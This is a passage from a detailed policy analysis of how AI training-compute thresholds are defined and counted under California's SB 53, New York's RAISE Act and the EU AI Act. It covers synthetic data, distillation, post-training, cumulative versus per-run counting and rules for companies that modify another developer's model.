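Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and earns $50 million a year could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations without needing a safety framework, even though the compute would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If its revenue then jumped to $1 billion, the heavier duties would begin only the following January. By contrast, a small laboratory controlled by a big retailer would be in the upper tier from the start, even if it earned nothing, because its parent's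 revenue counts.

SB 53's upper tier is meant for "well-resourced frontier developers". New York's repealed test of total compute spending fit that aim better, since it would have covered the start-up. But companies rarely publish what they spend on training, so outsiders would have found that test harder to check.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how SB 53 is working, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. That makes the missing start-up matter more, because California would receive its incident reports but not its assessments, made before anything goes wrong, of what the model might do.

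Neither state applies its heaviest duties to every capable model a large company makes. A company has those duties only if it passes the revenue test, and then only for its models above 10^26 operations, which leaves out capable models that are efficient or distilled enough to fall below that threshold. The September analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53. California encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require it. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that New York left out even the encouragement.

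### Who can interpret or change the definition?

In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure or any other part of the definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Under the enacted text, the department can only advise, although Curl wrote that it can update the definition.

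The recommendations must address all three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), and the California Department of Technology must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited comments on each definition until 1 June 2026.

Regular review is sensible for a rule built on fixed numbers. The legal research institute LawAI warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the expert report that preceded SB 53, that such thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. California requires a yearly review of the numbers, but the legislature can ignore the resulting advice.

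SB 53 gives no agency a general power to explain its terms. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can make rules only on which federal reporting standards a developer may follow instead of SB 53's own. The Attorney General must interpret terms such as "material" when deciding whether to sue, and a court could disagree. Curl urged officials to clarify the ambiguities in advance, since companies might otherwise wait through years of litigation for an answer.

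New York's regulator has more discretion. The amended act created an office in the Department of Financial Services and authorised it to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office could probably define a material modification, adopt a convention for counting operations, or decide whether synthetic data counts, but it probably could not lower the threshold to 10^25, because the act sets the number and an implementing rule can't contradict the act. The act also requires the office to report every year from 2028 with any recommended updates to the law, which suggests that changing the text remains the legislature's job.

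Neither state appears to have issued a rule or guidance on how to count training compute. New York's office, DIGIT, is new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, a week after DIGIT opened registration, the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes. Large developers must therefore decide whether they need to register without an explanation from the office of how to calculate the total.

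The duties attached to the definition may also grow. Spangler reported that Hochul had said New York might investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", and that Newsom's recent proposals in California included one. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If either state adds a shutdown requirement for frontier models, developers just below 10^26 operations will have much more reason to dispute which operations count.

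## What goes into the EU AI Act's cumulative total?

The EU AI Act counts more kinds of compute than the California and New York laws do. Article 51(2) sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Recital 111, in the act's explanatory preamble, describes that total as including compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Unlike the state laws, it lists synthetic data generation as an example, along with pre-training and fine-tuning.

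A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't create duties by itself, and three examples leave many questions unanswered. The European Commission published more detail on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. BioDiritto (2025), a legal research project at the University of Trento, reports that the Commission formally adopted the guidelines that November. BioDiritto's summary, last updated in May 2026, gives the same thresholds and formulas as the July text.

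The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the act authoritatively, and it could reject the Commission's reading. But the Commission alone enforces these duties and will follow the guidelines when it does, according to its policy page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that counts differently should expect to defend its method.

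### Why crossing 10^25 FLOP is not conclusive

Under SB 53, any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. The EU AI Act's legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as a very efficient one, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

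A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission about the model, but it must supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details of the model's design, data and training methods. It will also consider how far the total exceeds 10^25. The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification, and end only if the Commission accepts its arguments and tells it so. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

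The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. In its view, a model still poses the underlying risks even if the provider shows that its filters block dangerous requests. This seems right, because a provider exempted for its safeguards would no longer be required to keep them.

The Commission judges whether a model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case for exemption each time the leading models improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. If many of them are well behind the frontier, the Commission may have to consider exemptions one by one unless it raises the threshold, which Article 51(3) allows it to do without a new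 act of Parliament and Council.

### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

The presumption applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a provider first needs to know whether its model is one. The act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough, but it does not specify how much data is large.

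The guidelines use training compute as a single measure that combines a model's size with the amount of data used to train it. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for training a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

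In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules, first proposed 10^22 for models that generate text or images in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The Commission raised this to 10^23 after deciding that its reference models below that level were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

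The type of output matters because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers that no other output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet this part of the test.

The European Commission stresses in its answers to common questions that the criterion has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

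During the consultation, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines dropped the example and define text as including code. A provider could still argue that its coding model is narrow, but without the official example to support the claim.

Specialised scientific models can also exceed the higher threshold without triggering the presumption, which applies only to general-purpose models. A model trained on protein sequences with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would probably not be general-purpose. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is also limited to general-purpose models.

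### What the annex counts

The guidelines' general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all compute "that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, but its annex classifies the most common cases.

| Compute used for | Counted? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage | Yes | Follows from the general rule |
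| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider needed the discarded samples to find the ones it kept |
| Training weights (parameters) that the provider merges, averages or reuses | Yes | None given |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (searching for harmful behaviour) | No | They only diagnose the model |
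| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

The last item can change the total significantly. Activations are the intermediate values a network calculates on the way to a prediction. Training needs them again when it works backwards through the network, but a developer short of memory can discard them and recalculate them later. Doing this for the whole network adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. If the chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in such a run, only about 9 × 10^24 count. A provider that estimates its total from chip-hours therefore has to subtract the repeated work. The exemption makes sense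 because recalculating activations doesn't make the model more capable.

All floating-point operations count equally, whatever their precision. Article 51(2) counts only floating-point operations, whereas the American texts also include integer operations. A provider that did much of its training in integer arithmetic could therefore argue, on a literal reading, that this part doesn't count.

### Synthetic data

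Synthetic data is the biggest difference between the EU's count and the American ones. In the earlier example, a developer used about 10^26 operations to generate data and kept only a tenth of it. Those operations probably don't count in California or New York, but they do in the EU unless the data is public, and they alone come to ten times the EU threshold. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a provider generates 100 samples, keeps ten and counts the compute used for all 100.

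However, compute used for failed data-generation experiments is exempt if the provider discards the results. If a provider generates ten large batches with different prompts and trains on only one, the other nine could be failed experiments, which are exempt, or discarded samples, which count. The distinction seems to be whether the provider had to generate the rejected data to select the data it used. The nine unused batches are therefore probably exempt, unlike rejected answers to the same prompt.

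The exemption for public data is practical, because a provider collecting text from the internet often can't tell which parts an AI wrote. Private and public data have the same effect on a model. A provider just above 10^25 might be able to reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data and no longer counting the compute that generated it, although its competitors could then use the data too. The guidelines don't specify when the data must become public, or whether publishing only the selected samples is enough.

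Providers should include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, no matter who generated it. This applies even when a provider bought the data and the amount of compute is hard to find out.

An independent study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recommended leaving most synthetic data out. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) proposed counting by default all compute that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

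- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. For ordinary synthetic data, both answers are no, because other developers can reuse the data to train other models, much as they reuse human-written text.

The compute a model uses to generate its own training data can count toward the cumulative total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They count the compute used to generate its moves because the moves reflected the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only about 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more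 than 99% of the compute.

The study therefore counts less than the guidelines do, although it calls its approach inclusive by default. It raises serious practical objections to counting synthetic data. Two similar datasets can take very different amounts of compute, depending on how many samples their makers rejected. The well-known dataset UltraFeedback drew on 17 models, many from companies that haven't disclosed their compute. A developer can also use the same data for several models, and the guidelines have no rule for dividing the compute among them, so the full amount presumably counts toward each model's total.

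The case for counting compute used to generate synthetic data is still stronger. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it. Excluding it would also let a developer get a more capable model with a lower official total by using less compute for training and more for generating better data.

Under the study's proposal, providers would also not have had to track operations that together made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. For example, a provider might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training and 2 × 10^24 for many smaller jobs. The smaller jobs are about 18% of the total, so under this rule the provider could have left them out and stayed below 10^25. The guidelines have no such exemption, but they accept estimates within a 30% margin of error.

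### Teachers, reward models and merged models

The guidelines exempt the training of a teacher model, but they don't exempt running it. If the teacher writes private text for a smaller model to learn from, that text is synthetic data, and the better reading is that generating it counts. Suppose a provider pre-trains a student model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with a trillion parameters then writes another 2.5 trillion tokens for it:

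| Compute | FLOP | Counted for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student on the teacher's text | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the teacher's text | 5 × 10^24 | Yes, if the text is not public |
| Training the teacher | 10^26 (assumed) | No |

The student's total is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If the exemption also covered the teacher's outputs, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24 and the presumption wouldn't apply. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be more than 10^26.

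In another form of distillation, the teacher model calculates how likely each possible next token is at each point in existing text, and the student model learns to match those probabilities. It is less clear that these probabilities are "synthetic data", but producing them contributes to the student's capabilities, so the general rule points towards counting the compute used. Erben and colleagues would count it too.

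The exemption for reward models works the same way. Training a reward model doesn't count toward the total, which settles a question that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave open. Running it to score another model's attempts isn't on the list of exemptions and probably counts. Generating those attempts probably counts too.

The Commission doesn't explain why it exempts the training of teachers and reward models, but the study suggests a reason. Nobody can reliably measure how much of the compute used to train one model carries over to another through the first model's outputs. Leaving that compute out keeps the calculation manageable, but a student can then gain much of its ability from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own official total stays far lower. The Commission would have to use its power of designation for such a model.

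The guidelines treat merged models much more strictly than Erben and colleagues would. In their example, a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because the combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already have, so the total would be 10^25 FLOP, which is not above the threshold. The guidelines include the training of all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' rule probably tracks capability better in this case, but they admit that a developer could use it to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

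The guidelines don't mention merged models that share a base model. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10^24 FLOP each, and averages their weights. Counting pre-training once gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting it for each copy gives 1.6 × 10^25. The study recommends counting a shared base once, which must be right because the provider performed those operations only once.

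Reused weights can also come from another company. Under a separate test, the company modifying the model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### Two totals with the same name

These rules all apply to the cumulative total, which providers use to assess whether a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission defines "training compute" more narrowly, as only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A provider therefore uses the narrower total for the 10^23 threshold and the cumulative total for the 10^25 threshold.

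| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Updating parameters | 8 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Total that applies | 8 × 10^22 (narrow) | 1.3 × 10^25 (cumulative) |
| Above the threshold? | No | Yes |

Both models divide their compute in the same proportions and would be 30% above their respective thresholds on a cumulative count, but only the larger one exceeds its threshold under the guidelines. The Commission gives no reason for the difference, but the narrow total is easier to calculate, and the guidelines elsewhere emphasise simple tests for the many smaller companies that have to check whether the rules apply to them.

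It is also unclear exactly what the narrow meaning covers. Erben and colleagues word their main rule almost identically and interpret it to include AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The Commission may have meant something stricter, such as counting only the calculations that process training data and adjust the parameters. The two readings could produce very different totals for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

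### Training after release

The count continues after release under the Commission's guidelines, although Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment". The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. Any later development of that model by the provider, before or after it goes on the market, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. Providers below the threshold must monitor their total throughout the lifecycle.

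Suppose a provider releases a model after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training and then publishes two updates, each of which takes another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the presumption then applies. If the count stopped at the first release, the total would stay at 8 × 10^24.

A provider could argue in court that the Commission has gone beyond the recital, but the argument is fairly weak. Article 51(2) has no cut-off at deployment, and the recital describes what the total "includes" without excluding anything. The provider also trains each update before deploying it. Stopping the count at the first release would reward companies for releasing a model early and doing much of its training afterwards. The drawback of the Commission's approach is that the total can only grow, so a model updated for years could cross 10^25 through many small changes, none of which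 made it much more capable.

The AI Office's preliminary approach, set out in the consultation, would have divided this process into separate models. A provider that modified its own model would have created a distinct model, with its own systemic risk duties, if the modification significantly changed the risk. The office would have presumed such a change if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final version is simpler because a provider doesn't have to decide after every large update whether it has made a new model.

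This broad idea of a model also affects distillation. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and BioDiritto interprets the guidelines as generally treating a provider's distilled versions as part of the original model. On that reading, a small model distilled from the provider's own 10^26 model would share the larger model's classification, even though the teacher's training doesn't count toward a separate student's total. That exemption would then matter mainly for students with a large pre-training run of their own, like the one in the example above, and for students that learn from another company's model. This reading would partly close the kind of distillation gap that Curl identified in California.

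## Does compute add up across training runs, or is each run counted alone?

A law can apply its threshold to each training run separately or to the total compute from every run that led to a model. If each run is counted alone, a developer or inspector can measure one run at a time without knowing where the model's starting parameters came from. But developers can then stay under the threshold by splitting training into several runs. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, saves the parameters, and starts a second run of the same size from them. The final model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither run exceeded the threshold.

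Cumulative counting closes that gap, but it needs a rule for deciding which runs belong to which model. Developers build new models from the parameters of old ones and release several versions of the same model. Without a clear rule, a total could include training runs from years earlier, or a developer could restart the count by giving an update a new name.

If each run is counted alone, the law has to define when one run ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues warn that what counts as a separate training run is becoming ambiguous as developers train in more stages and update models continuously. If a developer pauses training for a week to replace faulty chips, that is presumably still one run. This is less clear if the developer also changes the data and the learning method during the pause.

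### One account under every law

Suppose a developer's records for a new language model show the following compute:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 × 10^25 |
| Evaluations | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| An earlier run, abandoned | 3.0 × 10^25 |

The developer performed 1.4 × 10^26 operations in all. After the abandoned run, it started over without reusing any of that run's parameters.

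*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute used for reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model's parameters and running the reward model that scores the attempts. Counting only the updates would give a lower total. All three probably count under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

Pre-training alone is below the 10^26 threshold. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, still just below the threshold, and adding synthetic data brings it to 1.05 × 10^26, just above. The same records give different totals under different laws. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the table divides every figure by ten for the EU.

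| Text | Total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 7.0 × 10^25 to about 1.05 × 10^26; the text is silent on stages | Only if both reinforcement learning and synthetic data count |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (never took effect) | 7.0 × 10^25, the largest single run | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Same range as the executive order | No, because the compute costs too little |
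| RAISE Act as signed (replaced) | Same range as the executive order | No, for the same reason |
| SB 53 (in effect) and the amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 9.5 × 10^25, or 1.05 × 10^26 if synthetic data counts | Probably not |
| EU AI Act (in force), as the Commission reads it | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even if the executive order counted fine-tuning, which is disputed, adding reinforcement learning to pre-training would not have put this developer over the threshold. Its total would have stayed below 10^26 operations unless the government also counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

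SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would not have covered the model, however its compute was counted. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, 1.05 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $74 million. Even the full 1.4 × 10^26, including the abandoned run and the evaluations, would have cost $98 million, just under the $100 million threshold in both bills.

In California and New York, the developer has probably not made a frontier model, because synthetic data probably doesn't count. The reward model's training and the evaluations are too small to change this, since adding them to 9.5 × 10^25 gives exactly 10^26 and both laws require more than that.

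The EU's guidelines include private synthetic data and leave out the reward model's training, the evaluations and the abandoned run. The proposal by Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data as well, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. (Without the division by ten, the developer would be far above 10^25 in the EU on any of these methods, since pre-training alone is seven times the threshold.)

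The abandoned run is the largest of the disputed items, and no text clearly counts it. Erben and colleagues compare such runs to earlier research, which helps the whole field rather than one model. But if the developer had started its main run from the abandoned run's parameters, the total in California and New York would have been 1.25 × 10^26, above the threshold even without any synthetic data. A developer close to the threshold therefore needs records of where its starting parameters came from as well as how long its chips ran.

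### A family of models

Developers often post-train one base model several times. According to SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI used the same base, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series models. For 18 months, the gains in OpenAI's models came from post-training alone.

Suppose the developer in the example makes three separate versions of its base model, for coding, mathematics and general assistance. It later builds a successor by training the coding version further. For simplicity, the example ignores synthetic data. All figures are in units of 10^25 operations.

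| Model | New compute | Counting each run alone | Adding up each model's own history | Adding up the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Coding version | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics version | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| Assistant version | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Successor to the coding version | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

If the law counts each run alone, the base model's compute doesn't count toward later models, and no model in the family reaches 10^26. If the law adds up each model's own history, the base model's 7.0 counts in full toward every later model, and only the successor reaches 10^26. If the law adds up the whole family's compute, the base model counts once, and the total reaches 10^26 when the developer trains the mathematics version.

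The Commerce Department's proposed rule would probably have counted each run alone. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 applied their thresholds to a model, which suggests adding up the compute from all its training runs, but neither included a method for doing so. SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but that test applied only to models that were already covered, and this base model was not.

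SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fit the method that counts the compute in each model's own history. Their total includes the original run and later changes to a "preceding foundation model", so the compute behind the coding version counts toward the successor's total and makes the successor a frontier model. The three versions stay below the threshold. The laws count the compute the developer used to train a particular model, and training the mathematics version did not contribute to the coding version. The mathematics version's training therefore should not count toward the coding version's total, though a regulator might argue that the words "any subsequent fine-tuning" include it because both are fine-tuned versions of the same base.

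Neither state limits how far back the count goes. If the developer keeps building on the same parameters, the total can only grow, and operations from several years earlier count as much as new ones. A developer can reset the total by pre-training a new base model from scratch, but it then has to pay for pre-training again.

The EU's approach is harder to apply. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, which would include the coding, mathematics and assistant versions. Its guidelines count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which on a literal reading means the base plus all three branches. If the family's figures were a tenth as large, that total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single version would have taken more than 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The guidelines don't explain whether the provider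 should add the branches together or use only the largest.

Using the largest branch fits the threshold's purpose better, because no version benefits from the others' post-training. Similarly, Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of several models in a product that sends each question to the most suitable one, because the combined models can typically do only what at least one of them can do alone. If the provider instead averaged the three versions' parameters into one new model, that model would draw on all three branches, and its total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Merging parallel branches is already standard practice at some companies, according to the same study.

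The successor is the easier case, because its total is at least 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not it counts as a new model. Its provider might argue that it does, because extensive further training on new data amounts to a new large pre-training run. Even then, the guidelines include the compute behind any existing parameters that a new model starts from.

A law that ignored the compute already used to train an existing model would leave a large gap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that expanding an existing model takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a larger one from scratch, and recommended that regulators account for this saving. At those rates, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations from scratch with between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 new operations. Adding the old and new compute together is cruder than adjusting for the saving, but a developer can do it from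 its own records without estimating how much the old training helped.

### How much compute now goes to post-training?

How much the two ways of counting differ depends on how much compute is used for training after the first run. Until recently, that later training used very little. Erben and colleagues estimated that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune the largest Llama 3 model on example answers, roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pre-training. They had to guess how many examples the developers used in each training step, and their estimate leaves out other kinds of post-training. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still described spending on reinforcement learning as "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise.

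The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed information about its reasoning models that month, but estimates of their post-training compute still vary widely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a closely related model, R1-Zero, used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of pre-training. R1 had more post-training stages than R1-Zero, which may explain part of the difference.

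Chip-hours also tend to overstate reinforcement learning's share of operations, the measure the laws use. Chips spend much of this stage generating text, which they do less efficiently than processing training data. In its cost estimates, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. At the middle of both ranges, 3.75% of the chip-hours comes to about 1.9% of the operations. At the extremes, the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

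Reinforcement learning compute has since grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Growth rates alone aren't enough to work out how large reinforcement learning compute is relative to pre-training compute. With the same base model, a tenfold increase could take it from 3% of pre-training compute to 30%, or from 0.5% to 5%.

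Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has reported a much higher share than DeepSeek's. It used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at frontier laboratories in general, but a specialised coding model is weak evidence for that. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, made a more cautious claim in a November talk. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), he compared the cost of complete post-training at the frontier with the cost of pre-training in early 2023, when pre-training was becoming too expensive for many researchers.

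Research on how best to divide a training budget doesn't settle how reinforcement learning's share will change. In experiments with models starting at 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew. Extra pre-training brought diminishing gains once the base model was good enough. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of training and found that pre-training should keep the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning rose at first and then fell. The experiments are closer to real training, but neither paper tested anything near 10^26 operations.

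Published figures for post-training compute range from around 1% of pre-training compute to more than 100%, and AI companies usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons. Post-training has clearly grown since 2023, but there isn't enough evidence to give a typical percentage for frontier models.

A compute count that left out reinforcement learning would miss much of what separates some models in capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. The test conditions varied, so small differences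 in score mean little.

### Why the choice matters more than it did in 2023

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with P operations and then does all its post-training in one run, using a fraction r of that amount. The total is P × (1 + r). If r is no more than 1, the two ways of counting give different answers whenever

10^26 ÷ (1 + r) < P ≤ 10^26

because the total is then above the threshold while each run is at or below it.

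| Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Pre-training compute at which the two methods disagree |
|---|---|
| 1% | From 9.9 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 25% | From 8.0 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 100% | From 5.0 × 10^25 to 10^26 |

When post-training uses only 1% as much compute as pre-training, whether runs are added together or counted alone affects almost no one, so it mattered little that Executive Order 14110 left the question open in October 2023. The middle row matches the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, since 20% of the total compute budget is 25% of pre-training compute. In the last row, a developer could use almost twice the threshold without any single run exceeding it, and could use even more by splitting post-training into several runs.

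Single-run counting would also give developers a reason to move compute out of pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a similar concern about a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for voluntary limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, he warned that limiting only pre-training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, with new safety risks. A single-run threshold would create the same incentive, but a weaker one, because it would still cover a very large reinforcement learning run.

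Some leading models may be close enough to 10^26 FLOP for the counting method to matter. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, as reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that, because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest ones could have used more. If the company kept adding reinforcement learning to one of the models below the threshold, cumulative counting would eventually put it over, but single-run counting might never do so.

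McCandlish also argued that regulation should take into account what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of individual training runs. This proposal goes further than adding runs together.

More post-training also makes it more important to decide what counts as one model. If a developer pre-trains a base model with 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP and post-trains three versions of it with 1% as much compute each, the whole family totals 7.21 × 10^24 FLOP, only 2% more than the base plus any one version's post-training. If each version instead takes 25% as much compute as the base, the family totals 1.225 × 10^25 FLOP, while the total for each version is 8.75 × 10^24. Whether the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies, at its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would then depend on whether the Commission adds the versions together, which its guidelines leave open.

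## Who is covered when someone modifies another developer's model?

Companies often build on a model that someone else trained, so lawmakers have to decide whether the second company takes on duties of its own. In the EU, it does if it trains the model further using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. SB 1047, which never became law, would have set the threshold at a fixed number of operations. California's SB 53, which is in effect, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, have no separate rule for modifiers, and their definitions can be read either to include the second company or to exclude it.

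### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier (a company other than the original provider, and not acting for it) becomes the provider of the modified model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

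It can be unclear who is modifying a model, because some companies let customers fine-tune one online without giving them its parameters. The Commission would assess these cases individually, and it suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. That points towards the company hosting the model as the modifier, and any further training by that company adds to the model's compute total.

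The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the standard formula, training on an extra trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 FLOP for one with a trillion. If both models were originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, the modification uses 10% of the original compute in each case. A fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP would make only whoever modified the larger model a provider, even though both modifiers trained on the same amount of extra data.

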